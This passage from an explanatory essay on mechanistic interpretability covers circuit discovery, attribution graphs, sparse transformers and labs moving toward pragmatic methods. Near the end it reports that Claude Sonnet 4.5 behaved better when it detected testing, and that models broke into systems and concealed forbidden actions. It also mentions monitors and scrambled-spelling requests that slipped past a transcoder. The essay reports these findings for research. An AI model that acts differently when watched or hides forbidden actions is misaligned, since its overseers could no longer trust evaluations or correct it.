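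The gain depends on the network and on how the method scores channels. When the researchers scored channels by activity instead of relevance, accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 80 to 82 per cent. In a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about 2 points. Requiring stability filters out only occasional cues. If every photograph of a horse in the collection showed grass, a channel for grass would appear in nearly every run and could become part of the certified circuit.

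The accuracy figures are harder to interpret than they look because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures assigned to its own class. A "crocodile" circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100 per cent. The last row of the table suggests that something like this may be happening, because those pictures don't show the class, and the circuits still output it 98 per cent of the time. Running each circuit on pictures of other classes would show how often it wrongly outputs its own.

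A circuit that classifies more accurately than the network is also a doubtful explanation of it. On the photographs selected to fool classifiers, the whole network chose the right class 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuits 94 per cent. On at least 87 per cent of these pictures, therefore, the circuits did not reproduce the network's mistake, so they cannot explain it. Anani and colleagues see the high score as a sign that the circuits capture the concept, and they may still be right about that.

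### Parts that keep the boundary

Lee and colleagues test whether a classifier can be split into one part per class so that the parts together give the same labels as the original. Circuits that always choose their own class would fail this test. The authors are strictest about inputs near the decision boundary, because overall agreement can hide errors there. If the parts change one in five labels in the fifth of the data closest to the boundary, and none elsewhere, they still agree with the original on 96 per cent of inputs.

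Each part starts as a copy of the whole network. A program then learns which neurons or channels to switch off, without changing the remaining weights, and the label is the class whose own part gives it the highest score. A split passes if it meets three conditions:

- Among the 20 per cent of inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest logits, the parts change at most 10 per cent of the labels.
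- No two parts share more than half of the units that they use between them.
- Each part leaves out at least 30 per cent of the network.

Lee and colleagues found no configuration that worked on CIFAR-10 for either ResNet-34 or DeiT-small, a vision transformer. Switching off whole channels produced distinct parts but changed too many labels near the boundary. Removing individual weights instead could preserve the vision transformer's labels, but only with parts that were almost identical.

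BERT, a language model, passed the test on a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes. The parts changed 5.2 per cent of the labels near the boundary, and no two parts shared more than 36 per cent of their units. BERT failed on news articles in four classes, where 21 per cent of the labels near the boundary changed. The contrast that Lee and colleagues draw between language and vision therefore rests on one success in two attempts. This kind of search found no acceptable split of the vision networks, but one may still exist.

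Lee and colleagues suggest that vision networks spread the information about each class over features that many classes share. The Vi-CD experiments suggest the same. Żukowska and colleagues also searched for circuits that distinguish two classes, such as a church and a golf ball, and most of the connections they found were in the circuits for both classes too. If the two classes use the same connections, the difference between them must lie in the signals those connections carry.

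### Localisation inside the network

A circuit in this sense may be just a heat map of the network's interior. It shows which parts influence a class, as an ordinary heat map shows which pixels do, and it can leave the same things unexplained. We can check this on the two-pixel network B, which outputs "yes" when both pixels are on or both are off.

If the photograph is (1, 1), painting out one pixel gives (0, 1). B's second unit outputs 0 for both pictures, so swapping its activity changes nothing and the program drops it. The remaining circuit is network A, which matches B on both pictures but gives the wrong answer for the blank picture. Repeating the search on random subsets of such pictures would not help, because the program would drop the second unit every time.

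Even so, these circuits are more informative than heat maps. Vi-CD tests each connection by intervening on it, and narrows the search from about 2,000 connections to about 200. The experiments with misleading text show that the parts it finds can be used to correct a mistake. In the philosophers' terms, the circuit shows the entities in a mechanism and part of their organisation, but not what the entities do.

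To explain why a network labels a photograph "car" and not "cat", researchers would first have to search for connections using that contrast. Vi-CD selects connections by a "target logit difference", but Żukowska and colleagues give no formula for it and name no rival class. A search based on the car logit minus the cat logit, with a cat painted in where the car was, would favour connections that separate the two classes and tend to drop those that only signal that some large object is present.

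Researchers would then have to find out what each remaining connection carries, for example by swapping its activity between a picture of a wheel and a picture of a plate with a dark rim. They would also have to work out from the weights how the receiving part combines its inputs, and test the account on new pictures, including some of cats and some near the boundary.

Reading the weights would be the hardest of these steps because the nodes in the graph are large. Vi-CD treats each MLP in ViT-B as a single node, but one MLP has about 4.7 million weights, roughly 20 times as many as the entire network that Nanda and colleagues explained. For future work, Żukowska and colleagues propose looking inside the connections for the neurons that carry the most interpretable information.

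## Can a full account be reached for the largest networks?

ViT-B, one of the vision transformers that researchers have searched for circuits, has 86 million parameters. Cammarata has examined neurons in language models, some of which have trillions. Most of the evidence on whether networks can still be explained as they grow therefore comes from language models. A language model's decision has the same form as an image classifier's, with a logit for each possible next token instead of each class.

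### Tracing one answer

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how a model produced one answer, without trying to explain the whole model at once. They first trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many candidate features, few of which are active at a time. An autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activity, whereas the transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features stand in for the computation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

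The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features. About 235 were active for each token, and the reconstruction error was about 22 per cent. If the transcoder simply replaces the MLPs, these errors build up from layer to layer. In a smaller model with 18 layers, replacing the MLPs left the most likely next token unchanged in about half of the cases tested. These were fairly hard cases, in which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident.

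To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing activity back. At each layer and token, an error node supplies the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's. They also hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The adjusted model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and the total input to any feature t is a plain sum,

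$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the value of an earlier node and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight between the two. Drawing each term as an arrow gives an attribution graph, which leads from the words of the prompt to the logit of the answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to raise the score for "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features.

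The researchers then tested this account in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento", as the account predicted.

The error nodes show how much of an answer remains unexplained. Suppose a feature that raises "Austin" receives 3.0 from the Texas features, 1.0 from the capital features and 0.5 from error nodes. Then 4.0 of its 4.5 input, or 89 per cent, comes from features we can interpret. But if half of the input to the Texas features comes from error nodes, we can trace only 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5 of the 4.5 back to words in the prompt, or 56 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues calculate both kinds of score for whole graphs. For one prompt in the 18-layer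 model, the scores were 0.80 for immediate sources and 0.61 for complete paths.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent. A trained researcher can then often understand the graph in outline within one or two hours.

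Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What the graphs leave out

Attention is the largest gap. An attribution graph shows what information moves between tokens, but not why the attention heads moved it. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", as a heat map would, but doesn't show the mechanism by which the heads drew on that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly traced the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945, without showing how the model had selected that year.

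The strength of attention between two tokens is a product of two quantities, one from each token, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features. If each token has about 100 active features, there are about 10,000 pairs. Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues used this sum to extend the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can be essential to the explanation. Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for well-known names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know about the suppressed features, even though their value is zero. Researchers found them by comparing a prompt that had a familiar name with one that had an invented name. Similarly, a graph for the input (1, 1) would omit the second unit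 of the two-pixel network B, which is inactive for that input but distinguishes B from A.

The transcoder may fail almost completely on unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text, so it did badly on the kind of input someone might use to evade a safeguard.

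Like the features of sparse autoencoders, the transcoder's features also split into overly specific ones. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them, but found none. They grouped related features by hand to make the graphs readable, which takes time and probably loses information.

Finally, the substitute model may reach the right answer through different computations than the original. To measure this, the researchers disturbed the same features in both models. One layer later, the directions of the resulting changes had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The differences grew over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged badly. The arrows are therefore more trustworthy over a few layers than over a whole network.

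Other groups can now check such results, though the accounts still contain error nodes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath later presented replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can also change the network instead of the method used to explain it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which nearly every weight is zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was left. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others, so training favors giving each concept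 its own place in the network.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that still did the task well, holding every other part at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on its task.

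One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron has a positive value for either kind of opening mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value to the end of the text, where its sign determines which mark gets the higher logit. This is a mechanistic explanation of the difference between the two logits, in a network that also predicts ordinary code.

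The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. To close a list inside a list, the model has to output two brackets instead of one. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether this average is high enough.

Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the limit is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list has 20 tokens, the average is only 0.1, the same as for a simple list with one bracket among 10. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues found that even the complete model failed on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

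Each of the three circuits interpreted by hand took about a day of a researcher's time, compared with months for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. But the researchers chose these circuits because they looked simple. Some nodes also had other roles outside the task. The quotation circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model.

Gao and colleagues call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger sparse models improve on both counts, but the researchers have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate the activity of one into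 the other. If this works well, a sparse model could help to explain an ordinary one, but the results so far are preliminary.

A circuit for one task does not show what its parts do in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore studied when each nonzero weight matters across all kinds of text. They switched off one weight, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places. To test a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied. For example, if switching the weight off everywhere raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it in those places reduces the rise to 0.002, the description recovers 80 per cent of the effect.

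To pass, a description had to recover at least 75 per cent and cover at most half of the text. Restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25 per cent. The table shows the share of sampled weights whose descriptions reliably passed on new text.

| Model | Share of weights that are zero, per cent | Nonzero weights with a reliable description, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | about 99 | 15.0 |
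| Sparse model trained on simple stories | about 98 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary model of the same design | 0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0 | 0.4 |

Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85 per cent of the remaining weights in the best model still have no reliable description. Some of these may be understandable only together with their neighbours. The descriptions that do exist cover when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

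### Splitting weights into components

In ordinary networks, single weights are rarely meaningful, but sums of them may be. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the originals. Each component should be simple, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, one such split is

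$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first component responds to the sum of the two inputs, and the second to the difference between them. For a picture with two equally bright pixels, the second component gives zero, so we can delete it without changing the output. Deleting any of the four original weights would change the output for that picture. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes the activity passing through a layer, this split describes what the layer does to that activity.

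The best split depends on the data. If most pictures had only one bright pixel, each of those pictures would need both of these components. Splitting the table into its left and right columns would then be better, because each picture would need only one component. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim raise the general problem that a learned split may reflect the goal researchers set for it instead of the model's own computation. The developers tested the early versions on toy models. Goodfire has continued this work with a method called VPD, published in 2026.

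### Building readable models from the start

Rudin made a more radical proposal in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argued that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation matches the model 90 per cent of the time, a user doesn't know whether it matches for a given decision. Rudin therefore proposed that, for medical or legal decisions, developers build a model whose actual calculation people can read, such as a short list of rules.

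Rudin called the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or the number of previous arrests. A single pixel means very little, so the argument is harder to apply to photographs. One design compares parts of a picture with stored examples and adds up the similarities, which lets a user see that a bird's head resembled a particular head from the training set. The sum is readable, but the similarities come from ordinary convolutional layers, which most need explaining and remain opaque. A user cannot tell whether those layers matched the heads by shape, colour or texture.

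Gao and colleagues' sparse models go further, since every layer has few connections, but they are less capable, at least with current training methods. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest where a simple model performs well enough, and it is little help to someone deciding whether to trust an existing large model.

### Is there a short explanation to find?

Finding an explanation may be too hard even where one exists. Suppose a network has 40 parts and we want the smallest set that reproduces a decision. There are about 1.1 trillion possible sets, and each extra part doubles the number. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many such searches are intractable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. Many remain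 intractable even if an approximate answer is enough.

These proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to analyze. Blum and Rivest proved decades ago that finding the best weights is intractable in the worst case, even for a network of three neurons. Engineers still train enormous networks successfully because they don't need the best possible weights. Similarly, researchers may not need to find the smallest possible circuit to explain a network.

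Some working circuits are easier to find than the smallest one. Suppose we remove 1,000 neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The decision is intact at the start and gone at the end, so at some point a single removal destroys it. We can find such a point in about 10 tests by repeatedly halving the range. The neurons left just before that removal form a working circuit with at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, though the circuit may be far from the smallest. The proofs rule out a fast program that always finds the smallest circuit. Claims that a circuit is minimal or that it works on every input therefore each need their own evidence.

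In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording argued that a network with millions of weights is far easier to understand through its training code than through its connections. A programmer can write the code that trains an object classifier in fewer than 100 lines, but the trained network stores what it has learned about the visual world in its weights. There may be no accurate description of the trained network that is short enough for a person to grasp.

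Fewer than 1 in 500 long strings of random bits have a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Trained weights are not random, so a large network may still have a much shorter description. Five frequencies and a formula were enough to predict the answers of the network that learned modular addition, which had about 227,000 weights. But modular addition has a short rule, and there may be no short rule for telling 1,000 kinds of object apart.

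If each of the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder had a ten-word description, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. The descriptions still wouldn't cover the connections between the features or the error nodes.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) concluded in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the search starts in the wrong place. They compare large models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which scientists do not explain molecule by molecule. They recommend starting from large-scale patterns in a model's activity and working down only as far as necessary.

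Lindsey and colleagues had already partly answered this proposal. A method that starts from a researcher's hypothesis can test only what the researcher thinks of, and they argue that finding the right hypothesis is often the hardest part. For example, they at first expected Haiku to choose its rhymes at the end of a line, but in the graph, features for possible rhyming words were already active before the line began.

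The length of a full account also matters less for a single decision, because a partial account can explain the decision if it is clear what the account leaves out. The quotation circuit explains one narrow choice this way. Haiku's graphs come closer to this for some prompts than for others.

AI systems could also do much of the reading. A language model produced Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's descriptions, and Cammarata wants to run experiments on neurons "at agentic scale", with AI agents testing explanations in large numbers. This weakens the objection that no person could read a full account. But agents can make the same mistakes as people, and make them faster. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled Haiku's features for addition from examples in text, they got several wrong, and discovered this only because they could check the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such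 complete list exists for photographs or requests in plain language, so automated descriptions need tests on new inputs. If the tested account is still too long for anyone to follow, people may be able to use it to predict a network's behaviour without understanding the network.

### Two laboratories change their aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering of networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* states that this goal still seems far out of reach, and that the field's useful results came from very incomplete understanding. The team now chooses a practical problem, picks a measurable proxy task for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

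Its main example was a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of harmful or deceptive behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to zero, partly because it had become better at detecting that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activity associated with this detection and subtracted it, which raised the rate to about 8 per cent. They did this without needing a circuit, let alone a full account. Nanda said in a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that this case had influenced the team's thinking.

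The team's own work on sparse autoencoders had been discouraging. For much of 2024, the team measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activity from few features. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much was enough. Practical tests were more informative. For instance, the team had predicted that classifiers built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, but the prediction was mostly wrong.

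According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". In writing, the team takes a milder position. It does not rule out that ambitious work could succeed with more time and investment, and it does not want all such work to stop.

Anthropic's team, which had developed attribution graphs, described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to safety research likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while methods that translate internal activity into text were making better progress.

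Other work is also more urgent. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Models have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. Monitors based on the new methods already run in Anthropic's products, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

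The Jacobian lens, one of the newer methods, reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers. It averages derivatives over many positions in text to get one linear map per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting a layer's activity into clusters and discarding those that gave poor results. The new version more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. For the prompt about Dallas, a lens of this kind might show "Texas" halfway through the network, but it would not show which weights produced "Texas" or how.

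### The remaining case for full understanding

Some researchers think the laboratories are giving up too early. One reply to DeepMind's post objected that major scientific advances rarely start with a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the effects of their theories. Others answered that most progress comes from small steps. Another reply, which linked to Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

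*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that practical tests can steer research away from understanding. Methods that look inside a model require extra resources, yet they compete on these tests with methods that only use its outputs. Researchers then keep the methods that perform better, whether or not they reveal how the model works. The essay adds that a system that describes a model's internal activity in words can report thoughts the model never had.

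The best argument for aiming at a full account is that a partial one can't rule out a hidden harmful mechanism. A partial account can show that such a mechanism exists, if it appears in a graph and an intervention confirms it. But when the graph shows nothing suspicious, a harmful mechanism may still be in the attention patterns, the inactive features or the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a failure of their own method to find problems would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because they might well have missed something. Using the most practical methods first does not remove this difficulty. To rule out a hidden mechanism, researchers need an account that puts an upper bound on what the unexplained parts can do.

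Goodfire and the Alignment Research Center continue to work towards such accounts. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition of or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata describes the modernised InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network that "I feel I mostly understand". Because this network is an image classifier, others can test that claim with the methods that worked on smaller networks, such as predicting its mistakes or rebuilding its circuits by hand.

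The Alignment Research Center's unexplained network with 432 weights is a useful test because its size is not what makes it hard to explain. Explaining it may teach researchers how to account for many small errors at once, which larger networks would also require. If researchers cannot explain it, cheaper computing and faster analysis are unlikely to be enough for the largest models.
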